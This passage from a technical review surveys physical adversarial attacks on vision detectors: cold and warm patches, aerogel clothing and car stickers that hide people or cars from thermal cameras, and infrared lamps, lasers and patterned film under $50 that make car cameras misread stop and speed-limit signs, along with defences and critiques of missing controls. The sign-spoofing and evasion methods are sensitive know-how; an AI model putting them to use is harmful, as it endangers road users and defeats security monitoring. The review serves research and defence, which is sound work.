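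The patch worked much better when it was larger. It reduced average precision by 93.9 points, to almost zero, when its sides were a quarter longer, and by 54.7 points when they were a quarter shorter. An earlier design from the same laboratory put a printed pattern and a metal one side by side, so each got only part of the area. The new patch uses transparent film, which lets both patterns cover the whole area. At the same overall size, the detector's average precision was 63.8% with the earlier design and 12.1% with the new patch.

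A thermal pattern can be even simpler if its outline is right. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) describes patches of insulating material with no internal pattern, so only their shape and position matter. In a digital test on 120 image pairs, the researchers counted an attack as successful only when YOLOv3 missed the person in both the visible and the infrared image. Optimised outlines succeeded 73.33% of the time. Circles, squares, rectangles and triangles of the same size in the same places succeeded between 0 and 15% of the time, so covering part of the body with a cold material was not enough by itself.

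None of these designs relies on ink to produce the thermal effect. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) describes a printed poster for the visible camera, with a separate cold patch stuck to its back for the infrared one.

### The low-emissivity suit and other detectors

Kim and colleagues also had a tailor make a shirt and trousers with 25 copies of the visible pattern, then stuck the two films on top in the shapes that the thermal pattern required. They filmed the wearer turning on the spot 6.5 metres from the camera, and at distances between 6 and 12 metres. The 30 videos contained 5,400 frames.

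The suit hid its wearer from the detector at several angles and distances, but the paper gives the success rates only as graphs and reports no trial of the same printed clothes without film. The physical trial therefore confirms that print and film together can work on real camera footage, but the evidence for the much smaller effect of print alone still comes only from pasted images.

The results also come from one detector, and the pattern was much less effective against others. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues simulated Kim and colleagues' design on a 3D model of a clothed person, viewed from all sides and from 2.5 to 20 metres away. They measured the share of people each detector missed, and used clothes with a random arrangement of print and thermal material as a control.

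| Detector | Kim and colleagues' pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Mid fusion | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Late fusion | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Visible image only | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Thermal image only | 4.0% | 0.6% |

Part of the fall reflects the harder range of views. But the random clothes accounted for at least half of the misses on the early- and mid-fusion detectors. An attacker who copied the published pattern and met a different detector would gain little. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues got far better results with clothing they optimised for each of these detectors, so the weak result here does not show that the detectors are safe from an attacker who has access to them.

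### When one attacked image is enough

A second camera does not automatically protect a model. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) found a much weaker benefit than the later study by Kim and colleagues did, although two researchers worked on both studies. Yu and colleagues attacked MFNet, a model that uses a visible and a thermal image to assign each pixel of a street scene to a class, such as car, person or background. They added faint, computed noise to one or both images, changing each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

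Noise in the visible image alone cut the model's accuracy score to 42% of its normal value. Noise in the thermal image alone cut it to 55%, and noise in both cut it to 34%. Attacking only the visible image thus caused most of the damage that attacking both did, even though the thermal image was clean.

The noise covered the whole visible image, which a printed sheet cannot do, and the task was to label every pixel rather than to find people, so this was not a test of a printed attack. It does show that a clean thermal image does not always keep the model accurate. MFNet was trained to combine the two images for accuracy in normal conditions, not to rely less on an image that an attacker had altered.

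*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports a similar result for models with three inputs. When one input was attacked, such a model did not necessarily outperform a model that had only that input. Training the model to identify the input that was inconsistent with the others improved its robustness without reducing its normal performance.

That remedy is harder to apply with two cameras. If the thermal image shows a person and the visible one doesn't, there is no third input to break the tie. A security system could raise an alarm whenever either camera reports a person, but it would pass on the false alarms of both.

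### CDUPatch and the print that reappears in sunlight

An attacker can also design a print that still shows up on a thermal camera. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) relies on inks of different colours warming by different amounts in the sun. In the paper's photographs, black areas absorbed more heat than white ones, and green areas more than red. One printed board can therefore carry a colour pattern for the visible camera and a warm-and-cool pattern for the thermal one, with no film or heater.

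To design such a board, the researchers first had to know how each colour would look in infrared. Without measuring surface temperatures, they printed colour gradients on foam boards, photographed them with visible and infrared cameras at the same time, and trained a small network on the images to predict each colour's infrared brightness. They then optimised a pattern so that its colours would fool the visible-light detector and its predicted infrared version would fool the infrared one.

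The paper's formula for surface temperature leaves out cooling by the air. In bright sun at 800 W/m², with an air temperature of 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.95, the formula gives about 106 °C for a black surface and 46 °C for a white one. The rough estimate in the previous section, which includes cooling by the air, gives a difference of 28 K instead of 60 K. The error does not affect the attack, because the team relied on the photographs to predict how the colours would look.

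The physical trials used printed boards 1.2 metres square, placed on car roofs and filmed from drones that carried both cameras. Success was the fall in the number of vehicles detected, relative to the number detected without a patch, at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Board | Success on visible images | Success on infrared images |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| Plain white | 5.5% | 10.9% |
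| Plain green | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Plain yellow | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Plain blue | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Plain red | 2.9% | 4.6% |

The optimised board is strong evidence against the claim that print always disappears from a thermal image. The plain boards show that a large printed object on the roof has little effect by itself. The table doesn't include a board with a pattern optimised only for visible light, which would have directly tested an ordinary printed attack.

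A digital test in the same paper gives a rough answer. Without the network that predicts infrared brightness, the attack's success on infrared images was 20.7% against YOLOv5 and 23.3% against YOLOv8, compared with 73.8% and 67.4% for the full version. However, removing the network also cut success on visible images from 69.2% to 41.3% against YOLOv5, so the two versions evidently differed in more than their infrared appearance.

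The headline success rates also need care. The paper's main digital comparison gives each detector a single rate, such as 71.5% for YOLOv5 on the team's own drone images. That is exactly the average of its visible and infrared rates, 69.2% and 73.8%, and the same holds for YOLOv8. The average doesn't show how often a detector misses the same vehicle in both images, which is what matters if the system raises an alarm when either one shows a car. Given YOLOv5's two rates, that share could be anywhere between 43% and 69%.

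Long and colleagues report that three versions of the board worked from every side of the car and out to 90 or 100 metres, though they lost effect when the car's heading differed from the camera's by more than 50 or 60 degrees. Weather is probably a tighter limit, because the strength of the infrared pattern varies greatly with sunlight. By the same rough estimate, the 28 K gap between black and white shrinks to about 3.5 K under heavy cloud, with sunlight of 100 W/m². Low winter sun would usually give something in between. The team argues that the pattern remains observable on cloudy days because some sunlight is still present. A camera that adjusts its contrast automatically might restore part of a weak pattern, but the team trained its network under stable lighting and describes no trials at night or across seasons.

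Digital tests can completely hide this dependence on sunlight. Two papers tested the attack on LLVIP, a collection of paired images made for research on low-light vision. Long and colleagues report success rates of 63 to 73%. Zhu, Ming and colleagues report that the attack hid 24.3% of targets in LLVIP from COMO, and between 44 and 55% in three other datasets. But a street scene after dark has no sunlight to warm the board, so the infrared pattern that the researchers pasted into such images would not exist.

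## Near-infrared cameras: experiments with invisible light

The CDUPatch boards needed sunshine to show up in a thermal image. A near-infrared camera records reflected light, as an ordinary camera does, so a printed pattern can appear in its images at any temperature. This makes near-infrared sensing a weaker defence than thermal imaging. An attacker can also shine near-infrared light on a scene without anyone nearby noticing.

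### When print survives

The brightness that a camera records at one point of a surface is proportional to:

∫ E(λ) R(λ) S(λ) dλ

Here E is the light falling on the surface at wavelength λ, R is the share the surface reflects, and S is the sensor's sensitivity. The integral adds up the contributions from all wavelengths. The infrared lamps on security cameras emit mostly around 850 nanometres (nm), so at night two printed colours look different to the camera only if they reflect different shares of that light.

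Different clothing dyes often reflect similar fractions of near-infrared light. In *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) photographed patterned clothes with the same camera through different filters. The patterns faded beyond 700 nm and faded further in a narrow band around 850 nm. The team also sampled 50 reflectance curves from each of two scenes. The curves varied widely in visible light but almost coincided near 850 nm. Colour disappears too, because the sensor's red, green and blue pixels respond about equally to near-infrared light.

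Black printing inks differ in how much near-infrared light they absorb. Carbon black, a common pigment in black toner and ink, absorbs near-infrared almost as strongly as visible light, whereas most organic dyes absorb little at 850 nm. Suppose that at this wavelength white paper reflects 80% of the light, a dye-based black 70% and a carbon black 5%. The dye-based black would look only slightly darker than the paper, but the carbon black would be one-sixteenth as bright as the paper. These values are illustrative, because the studies of near-infrared attacks give no measured reflectances for either kind of ink.

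To a near-infrared camera, a colour print that uses carbon only in its black areas would show only part of its pattern, because the coloured areas would fade into the paper. A pattern optimised in full colour would probably lose much of its effect. An attacker who knew which inks stay dark could instead design the pattern for the camera's grey image.

Niu and colleagues used two kinds of tape to change how clothing looks to a near-infrared camera. Black plastic tape reflects little near-infrared light, while retro-reflective tape, the material on safety vests, sends light back towards its source. Security cameras usually have their infrared lamps around the lens, so the retro-reflective tape sends the light back into the camera and looks white. Retro-reflective tape that looks black to the eye also works, so the wearer can appear to be in plain dark clothes.

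The team divided a computer model of the body into 31 parts and searched for the combination of black and white parts that most reduced the confidence of the detector YOLOv5. They needed only the detector's output. In the physical trial, people wearing the taped clothes moved about 3 to 5 metres from the camera and showed all sides of their bodies. The attack success rate, measured as the fall in the number of people detected, was 87.93%. Clothes covered in white tape reached only 31.52%, so most of the effect came from the arrangement of the tape.

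Niu and colleagues also retrained the detector on near-infrared video, which made it easier to fool in a digital test. Random arrangements of black and white hid 79.80% of people from the retrained detector and 12.88% from the original. The team attributes this to the lack of variety in near-infrared images. But the training video showed only 13 people, so a larger and more varied collection might have made the detector harder to fool.

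### Why cameras go without a filter

Most consumer cameras have an infrared-cut filter, which passes visible light and blocks near-infrared. Without it, colours look wrong, because some near-infrared passes through the sensor's colour filters and registers as red, green or blue. Some security cameras move the filter aside at night, which makes the picture usable but the colours inaccurate.

Some cars have cameras without an infrared-blocking filter, because near-infrared light helps them detect obstacles in the dark. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) write in *Invisible Reflections* that manufacturers seldom disclose this, but that to their knowledge the Tesla Model 3 is one example. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) add sensing systems by Mobileye and Mercedes in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, and give cost and the detection of lane markings as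 further reasons to omit the filter.

By day, an unfiltered car camera records visible and near-infrared light together, so printed patterns remain in its images and it does not provide the proposed defence. It is also vulnerable to attacks with near-infrared light, which usually appears magenta, purple or red in its images. A driver who might notice a strange sticker on a stop sign would not see this light, and cars generally do not show drivers the images that the software uses.

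### From hidden faces to altered signs

Researchers first used this weakness to protect privacy. In 2012 and 2013, Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen described a face-worn device with near-infrared lights that stopped software from detecting the wearer. A 2018 attack called Invisible Mask used infrared lights inside a hat to defeat face recognition.

Later work targeted cars. *I Can See the Light* (2021) describes using infrared lamps to create false traffic lights and objects in camera images and disrupt the software that tracks a car's position. The tests included a Tesla Model 3. Sato and colleagues point out that the attacker had to keep the light aimed at the camera of a moving car. *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* describes shining a laser at the traffic light instead. Mirrors inside the housing scatter the beam, so the camera records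 what looks like a genuine signal.

Sato and colleagues applied the same idea to road signs. They projected a spot of infrared laser light onto a sign and used a computer search to choose its position, size and strength. In the main indoor tests, with the camera 3 metres from the sign, the attack succeeded every time against all the models. It was less reliable when conditions changed. On a stop sign, a spot optimised for a camera 6 metres away never fooled the detector YOLOv3 at 4, 5 or 7 metres. Outdoors, the software misread the sign in at least 80.5% of video frames from a car moving at up to 13 km/h. Randomly placed spots rarely caused errors on stop signs, but they caused errors on speed limit signs 10 to 100% of the time, depending on the model, so some of the success on speed limit signs required little optimisation.

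### Projecting a pattern for under $50

An attacker using a single laser spot has little control over how the software misreads a sign. Zimmer and colleagues wanted to choose the misreading, for example to make a stop sign register as a speed limit. A projector could cast a detailed infrared pattern but would cost tens of thousands of dollars. They instead used equipment costing less than $50, shining an infrared lamp onto the sign through transparent film printed with a pattern of small squares.

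The squares block the infrared light. The parts of the sign in their shadow keep their normal colours, while the surrounding parts shift towards red in the camera image. To simulate this, the team used:

new value = old value + ρ × old red value

They applied the formula to each pixel's red, green and blue values, with a different ρ for each colour. Each ρ represents how strongly the lamp affects the image, and it shrinks as daylight increases because the lamp's output stays the same.

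The attack is black-box and uses only the probability that a sign classifier gives to each kind of sign. A program starts with squares in random places, moves some of them, and keeps the change if it makes the wrong answer more likely. In the digital tests under dim light, it needed an average of 68 attempts to make a classifier misread German signs as any other sign, and 376 to make it misread a stop sign as a chosen speed limit. For the physical trials, the team optimised each pattern over random changes of angle, distance, brightness and blur, following the method of Athalye and colleagues.

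The attacker may not need access to the classifier in the target car. When the researchers made patterns for one classifier and tested them digitally on another, between 56% and 77% still worked.

The physical trials covered five goals, with ten patterns for each. The figures for a stationary camera are the share of patterns that worked, and those for a moving car are the share of video frames in which the attack succeeded.

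| Goal | Indoors, stationary | Outdoors, stationary | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a speed limit as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Read a speed limit as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Read a stop sign as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Read a sign as any other sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Fail to detect the sign | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

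Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about three in four, so the 100% figures are less certain than they look. The tests with a moving car, which started 30 metres from the sign, are more persuasive. In one video, the software gave the attacker's chosen answer in 162 of 163 frames, so software that requires the same result in several frames would have accepted the wrong sign. The classifiers read the signs correctly when the lamp shone on them without a pattern, so the added light alone did not cause the errors.

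Daylight is the main limit. The stationary trials took place at about 1,000 lux, the level of a very dull day, whereas direct sun can reach 100,000 lux. The team's digital tests on German signs and the detector YOLOv8 show how quickly success falls:

| Light on the sign (lux) | Speed limit read as the lowest one | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Sign hidden from YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 76% | 100% |
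| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 69% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 57% | 99% |
| 4,000 | 41% | 15% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 1% | 85% |

A more powerful lamp would raise these limits but cost more. With equipment like the team's, the danger is greatest at dusk, at night, indoors and under heavy cloud. Headlights made no significant difference in the team's tests.

Zimmer and colleagues did not attack the software of any production car. They assumed that the car relies entirely on cameras, although some cars can also check speed limits against a map. They argue that maps are often missing or out of date, and that a car would probably brake if the map and the sign disagreed. They reported the attack to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi.

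### Detecting the pattern by counting shapes

General software defences helped only partly. In the digital tests, smoothing the image or retraining the classifier on attacked images cut the attack's success rate from 95% to between 62 and 68%. Zimmer and colleagues therefore designed a detection method specifically for this attack.

A normal road sign contains a few simple shapes, and the projected squares add many more. The method uses Segment Anything, a general model that divides an image into regions, to count the shapes on the sign. If the count exceeds a threshold, the system treats the image as an attack.

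The paper reports an F1 score of up to 99% for this method. The score combines precision, which here is the share of alarms that are real attacks, with recall, which is the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It also depends on the proportion of attacked images in the test, and here they far outnumbered normal ones. The last column of this table gives the F1 a useless system would get by raising an alarm at every image.

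| Camera | Attacked images caught | False alarms on normal images | F1 | F1 if every image raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 98% of 400 | 0% of 54 | 99% | 94% |
| In a moving car | 75% of 1,158 | 3% of 476 | 85% | 83% |

On the stationary images, the method caught nearly every attack without a false alarm. From the moving car, it missed a quarter of the attacked images, probably because distant signs were too small to divide reliably. It still rarely raised a false alarm, so the F1 score of 85% understates how well it did.

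On real roads, however, even rare false alarms would be a problem. If one image in 1,000 were under attack, the error rates from the moving car would produce about 45 false alarms for every correct one, and F1 would fall to about 4%. Combining several frames might help, though the same errors may recur from frame to frame.

The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same images they used to measure performance. The best threshold was 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving car, so a working system would need a rule for adjusting it as a sign gets closer. An attacker who knew about the method might also switch to fewer, larger shapes, which the researchers did not test.

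### What a filter blocks and what it costs

An infrared-cut filter blocks infrared light before it reaches the sensor, whatever pattern the attacker chooses. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) tested one against an attack they designed, a spinning display of infrared lights mounted in front of a road sign. The spinning blades are hard to see when the lights are off. The display fooled many of the 12 models in the study, especially from 10 metres or more. In five drives towards a sign at up to 10 km/h, seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of the frames.

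The researchers then used the same type of sensor with and without a filter. Two classifiers misread every image taken without the filter, but correctly read every image taken with it, with an average confidence of about 93%. The filter should also block the laser spots and projected patterns described above, because they rely on near-infrared too. But it cannot stop visible light. Kühr and colleagues built a visible version of their display, and its blue, cyan and magenta circles succeeded in every test against a stop sign.

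Researchers disagree about whether cars should have the filter. Sato and colleagues recommend that manufacturers fit one or adopt another adequate defence. Zimmer and colleagues consider it impractical because it would impair vision at night and in poor light, make lane markings harder to detect, and add to the cost of every camera. Experiments directly support the filter's benefit. The objections are plausible, but the size of the drawbacks remains unclear because none of the three papers measures how many pedestrians or lane markings a car would miss with a filter.

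Changing the signs instead of the cameras did not work well either. Zimmer and colleagues covered a sign with infrared-absorbing film and found that the film made the sign harder to recognise in ordinary daylight.

Kühr and colleagues also tried a software alternative. On their sensor, the edges of a bright infrared light contain more red and blue than green. A program that detected this pattern raised only two false alarms on about 27,000 normal images, but caught 55 to 99% of attacked ones, depending on the test. The colour signature varies between sensors, so each camera model would need its own version of the program.

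The filter has another drawback against printed patterns, because it restricts the camera to visible light, where they appear at full contrast. A security camera that moves its filter aside after dark is protected from infrared light by day and partly protected from printed patterns at night. But it has no protection from infrared light at night, when there is little other light to mask an attacker's lamp.

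Using two cameras, one with an infrared-blocking filter and one that records only near-infrared, could avoid this choice. A projected infrared pattern would appear only in the second image and a dye-based print mainly in the first, so a difference between the images could reveal either attack. Carbon ink could still show up in both. A thermal camera would be a more independent second sensor because it records wavelengths at least nine times longer than 850 nm, so it would not detect the light from these lamps.

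## Physical trials of patterns made for thermal cameras

Since 2021, researchers have tried to hide people and cars from thermal cameras with light bulbs, insulating cloth, warming and cooling patches, electrically controlled panels and metal stickers. In several trials, they reported that a detector missed more than 90% of its targets at close range. But covering part of a warm body also makes it harder to detect, whatever the pattern, and only some of the trials measured how much this contributed to the result.

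### Bulbs on a board

A light bulb turns most of its power into heat, so a thermal camera records it as a bright spot that fades smoothly towards the edge. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* measured this spot and reproduced it in software as a bell-shaped curve. The program could choose only where each bulb went, not the brightness of every pixel, which weakened the attack. In digital tests, 22 simulated bulbs lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 by 64.12 percentage points, compared with 74.57 for a freely drawn greyscale pattern. Using 36 bulbs increased the drop by less than three points.

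The team built a lit board 35 centimetres square. Several people walked the same route once with the lit board, once with a blank board of the same size and once with no board. They were 3 to 15 metres from the camera and up to 45 degrees to either side of it. The 20 videos, half of them shot indoors, gave 1,853 frames for each condition. The lit board lowered average precision by 34.48 points and the blank board by 14.91.

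A blank board thus produced 43% of the effect by covering part of the warm body. The bulbs account for the other 19.57 points, but their arrangement may not explain all of that. The team did not report filming a board with randomly placed bulbs, and any cluster of hot spots might confuse a detector somewhat.

The same caution applies to the tests on other detectors. In physical trials, a board designed against three detectors at once lowered the average precision of two others, Cascade R-CNN and RetinaNet, by 21.67 and 25.17 points. If a blank board would have lowered their precision as much as it lowered YOLOv3's, the bulbs accounted for only about 7 and 10 points of these drops.

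Bulbs stay hotter than the body in any ordinary weather, an advantage over the cooler materials that came later. But they need batteries, they work only while the board faces the camera, and their glow is conspicuous, especially at night.

### Insulating clothes and patches

Insulation has the opposite effect. It slows the flow of body heat, so its outer surface stays closer to air temperature and looks dark in a thermal image. The researchers used aerogel, a light, porous solid that conducts heat very poorly. Each part of the body is either covered or not, so the pattern has two shades.

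The clothing in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* is covered in a repeating pattern that looks like a QR code, so some of the pattern is visible whichever side faces the camera. Five volunteers turned on the spot at distances of 3, 5 and 7 metres, indoors and outdoors, in four outfits. Each outfit appeared in 900 frames.

| Outfit | Fall in average precision (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 4.0 |
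| Clothes insulated all over | 22.8 |
| Random pattern of insulation | 28.3 |
| Optimised pattern of insulation | 64.6 |

These are the most informative controls in any of the trials on people. Full insulation covers more of the body than either pattern but had the smallest effect of the three. A uniformly cool torso still has the shape of a torso, with a warm head above it. The optimised pattern outperformed the random one by 36.3 points, so more than half of its effect came from the arrangement of the material.

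The clothing worked best from the front and back and worst from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. When the wearer faced the camera, the detector missed them in more than 80% of frames between 3 and 7 metres, and the miss rate fell quickly beyond 7 metres. The team used a confidence threshold of 0.7 for these angle and distance tests. At the more usual 0.5, some of the misses would have counted as detections.

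Wei, Yu and Huang replaced the pattern with a single piece of aerogel and optimised only its outline and position. Because the optimisation would otherwise scatter covered pixels all over the body, they added a reward for keeping the pixels together in one shape that a person could cut out. This reduced the share of successful attacks in digital tests from nearly 100% to 93.6%. The optimised outline succeeded 59.68% of the time in random positions, and ordinary shapes in the optimised position succeeded 54.16% of the time, so outline and position mattered about equally.

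They then filmed a pedestrian wearing a patch. The success rate here is the share of frames in which the detector missed the person at a threshold of 0.5.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Facing the camera, standing, indoors, 4 metres away | 94.67% |
| Turned 10 degrees | 92.04% |
| Turned 20 degrees | 89.05% |
| Turned 30 degrees | 83.38% |
| 6 metres away | 77.25% |
| Sitting | 76.70% |
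| Outdoors | 87.70% |

Each rate comes from about 200 frames, filmed over 20 seconds while the person moved by no more than 5 degrees. The frames are too similar to count as 200 separate tests, so small differences between the rows mean little. The 17-point drop between 4 and 6 metres is probably real, because the clothing and most later designs also became less effective with distance.

A patch takes half an hour to make, compared with ten hours for the clothing, but it works only over an arc of about 60 degrees, while the clothing covers every side of the body. Wei, Yu and Huang suggest that at least six patches could cover the full circle. Six would take three hours to make, which reduces the patch's advantage but is still less than a third of the time for the clothing.

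### Warming and cooling patches

Insulation can only make parts of the body look cooler. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used two kinds of adhesive patch. One heats itself to about 53 °C for six hours and looks brighter than the body in a thermal image. The other stays at about 24 °C for four hours and looks darker. Each patch appears as a plain block, so the attacker can vary only the number, size, shape and position of the blocks, which the team chose with a black-box search.

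These patches are much easier to conceal than a board of bulbs. The wearer can cover them with another garment, and in the team's example images this barely changed what the infrared camera recorded.

In the physical trial, the attack success rate was the share of people that YOLOv5 would normally have found but missed because of the patches. It was 95.7% at 1 metre and 96.6% at 2 metres, then fell to 36.0% at 3 metres and 31.0% at 4 metres. The team attributes the drop to the camera, a phone attachment with 160 × 120 pixels, which blurred the shapes at a distance. The camera in the clothing trial had 16 times as many pixels. A better camera would show the shapes more clearly, which could help the attacker, but it would also show more of the person. The trial can't show which effect would be larger.

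In the digital tests, the arrangement of the blocks hardly made a difference once they covered enough of the body. With four medium-sized blocks, the optimised layout hid 40.4% of people and a random one hid 23.9%. With seven large blocks, the rates were 89.9% and 88.4%.

Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, used only cold patches, arranged as lines, a triangle or an ellipse. The physical success rates, averaged over several distances, were 61.1% for lines, 61.2% for triangles and 96.2% for ellipses. In the digital tests, finding a pattern that worked took an average of 71.7 queries to the detector for lines, 113.1 for triangles and only 2.57 for ellipses. If the second or third attempt usually succeeds, the exact ellipse can't matter much, and a large cold oval on the body may be enough.

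### Panels with adjustable temperatures

All of these designs are fixed once made. In *AdvDisplay*, Li, Wan and colleagues built a panel that can change its thermal pattern, using thermoelectric coolers, which are flat devices that pump heat from one face to the other in a direction set by the current. Each cell can take any temperature between 20 and 50 °C, which gives a full range of greys instead of two or three shades. If the detector changes, the attacker can load a new pattern instead of building a new object.

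Heat leaks between neighbouring cells and blurs the pattern, and a panel with strong contrasts uses a lot of power. The team therefore made its optimisation favour small temperature differences between neighbours and temperatures close to the surroundings. This reduced the success rate in digital tests from 59.6% to 48.2%, and the estimated power from 254 to 196 watts. An hour's use would still take about as much energy as two large laptop batteries hold.

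When a volunteer held the panel 2 metres from the camera, YOLOv5 missed the person 96.1% of the time. This miss rate fell to about 42% at 5 metres and was 12 points lower outdoors than indoors. It stayed high at angles of up to 30 degrees from the front. The camera again had only 160 × 120 pixels.

For comparison, the team filmed a second volunteer who held nothing. This confirms that the detector worked, but it can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the panel, which is about 36 centimetres square, almost exactly the size of the bulb board. In the digital tests, a panel with random temperatures hid 29.6% of people, more than half the rate of the optimised one. The difference was clearer in average precision, which was 87.2% for the random panel and 41.2% for the optimised one. The team could easily have added a physical trial with the panel switched off.

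### Metal stickers on cars

Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, changed a surface's emissivity instead of its temperature, using aluminium film with an emissivity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for a car's bodywork. The film needs no power and doesn't run down. The team built a 3D model of a Mercedes from thermal photographs of a real one, and optimised the outlines and positions of five stickers to work from every side and from above.

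The researchers tested the stickers on two real cars, one black and one white, and collected 3,688 thermal images in open-air and underground car parks. They also tested the stickers on small model cars warmed with hot water to imitate a running engine. The table gives the share of cars that the detector Faster R-CNN missed at a threshold of 0.6.

| Car | Optimised stickers | Random shapes | No stickers |
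|---|---|---|---|
| Real, engine running | 91.49% | 6.21% | 0.66% |
| Real, engine off for an hour | 88.42% | 5.72% | 1.86% |
| Model at 1:24 scale | 84.86% | 35.37% | 19.08% |

Randomly cut stickers had almost no effect on the detector when tested on the real cars. This is the clearest evidence from any of the trials that an optimised thermal pattern can defeat a detector by its design and not just by covering the target.

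Tests on model cars were less reliable than tests on real ones, because random stickers hid the model cars almost six times as often. This weakens a result from Wei, Yu and Huang, who also tested their aerogel patches against an aerial vehicle detector and fooled it in 696 of 750 frames. According to Zhu, Liu and colleagues, the vehicles in that test were model cars. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues adapted Wei, Yu and Huang's method to their own 3D car, it hid the car from Faster R-CNN in 14.97% of views, slightly less often than random shapes did.

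In digital tests, the stickers also transferred well to six detectors that the team had not used in the design. These detectors missed between 73% and 96% of the cars, though two of them, SSD and YOLOv3, were already weak and missed 46% and 50% of cars with random stickers.

The team filmed on a sunny day at about 25 °C. In theory, the stickers should disappear from the thermal image when the car and its surroundings are at the same temperature. An hour after the engine stops, a car may still be warm, so the second row of the table doesn't test this prediction. A car that has stood overnight in an underground car park would be a much harder case for the attacker.

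### One pattern for everyone

Many reported success rates come from patterns that a program fitted separately to each image. Such a rate shows how often some successful pattern exists. It can't show how often one finished garment would work, because a real attacker has to make the garment before knowing exactly what the camera will record. Using s(x, p) again for the detector's confidence that image x with pattern p contains a person, the two kinds of attack reach these average scores:

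fitted to each image: average over x of [ min over p of s(x, p) ]

one universal pattern: min over p of [ average over x of s(x, p) ]

The fitted score can never be higher than the universal one, so fitted patterns always look at least as strong. A universal pattern is the more practical threat because someone can design it once, copy it and give it to people who know nothing about the detector, and it doesn't have to change when the wearer moves.

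*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) presents a design of this kind, the Universal Physical Patch Attack. It consists of cold patches with smoothly curved edges, arranged the same way on every wearer. The researchers call it the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors. That is doubtful, since the bulb board and the aerogel clothing were also optimised over many pedestrians, and several volunteers used the same finished object. The study's more important contribution is the breadth of its digital tests, which cover nine detectors and five sets of thermal images.

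The average success rate across the nine detectors ranged from 52.59% to 77.90%, depending on the image set. A pattern succeeded if it lowered the score of a person the detector had originally found to below 0.5. But the researchers optimised a new pattern for each of the 45 combinations of detector and image set, so the patterns are universal across people but not across detectors or places.

Separate tests measured how well a pattern works on images and detectors it was not designed for. A pattern designed for YOLOv3 hid 62.42% of people in the images used to design it. In the four other image sets, it hid between 34% and 77%, and 49% on average. Against the eight other detectors, it hid between 14% and 63%, and 45% on average. An attacker who knows neither the detector nor the location could therefore still expect to succeed fairly often, but far from always.

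In the physical trial, the team took 232 outdoor images with a camera of 384 × 288 pixels. YOLOv3 missed the wearer every time between 4.8 and 6 metres, and 85.29% of the time at 8.4 metres. The paper gives an overall success rate of 92.59%, a little below the average of about 95% across the seven distances. It gives no breakdown by angle. The patches stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours, so they last longer than the cooling patches in the HOTCOLD Block study.

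One digital test casts doubt on how much the coldness of the patches matters. When the researchers changed the patches from the darkest shade to the brightest, as if they were hot instead of cold, the success rate fell only from 62.42% to 51.59%. The shades in between gave 53 to 61%. Much of the effect may therefore come from breaking up the image of the body, whatever the patches' temperature.

### Missing controls, old detectors and one season

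The bulb study introduced the blank-board control in 2021, but most later trials on people did not follow it.

| Trial | Detector in the main physical trial | Control for covering the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, 2021 | YOLOv3 (2018) | Blank board |
| Aerogel clothing, 2022 | YOLOv3 (2018) | Random pattern and full insulation |
| Shaped aerogel patch, 2023 | YOLOv3 (2018) | None reported |
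| HOTCOLD Block, 2023 | YOLOv5 (2020) | None reported |
| Car stickers, 2024 | Faster R-CNN (2015) | Random stickers |
| AdvDisplay, 2025 | YOLOv5 (2020) | None reported |
| Universal Physical Patch Attack, 2026 | YOLOv3 (2018) | None reported |

In three of the trials without a control, the thermal attacks did better than in digital tests, although printed patterns often do worse on real objects. The HOTCOLD blocks went from 40% in digital tests to 96% at 1 and 2 metres, the adjustable panel from 48% to 96%, and the universal patches from 62% to 93%. Close range and small numbers of volunteers may explain part of the difference. Covering the body could explain another part, and testing a blank object of the same size would have shown how much.

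This matters when choosing a defence. If an attack works mainly by covering the person, any large cool object is a threat, including an umbrella or a sheet of cardboard, and a buyer should ask how well the detector finds partly hidden people. If it works mainly because of its pattern, it makes more sense to train the detector on adversarial patterns.

These trials also used old detectors. Even the 2026 study tested its footage of people only on YOLOv3, which came out eight years earlier, and none of the study's nine detectors is newer than about 2021. None of the trials tested the later YOLO versions that researchers have already attacked with printed patterns.

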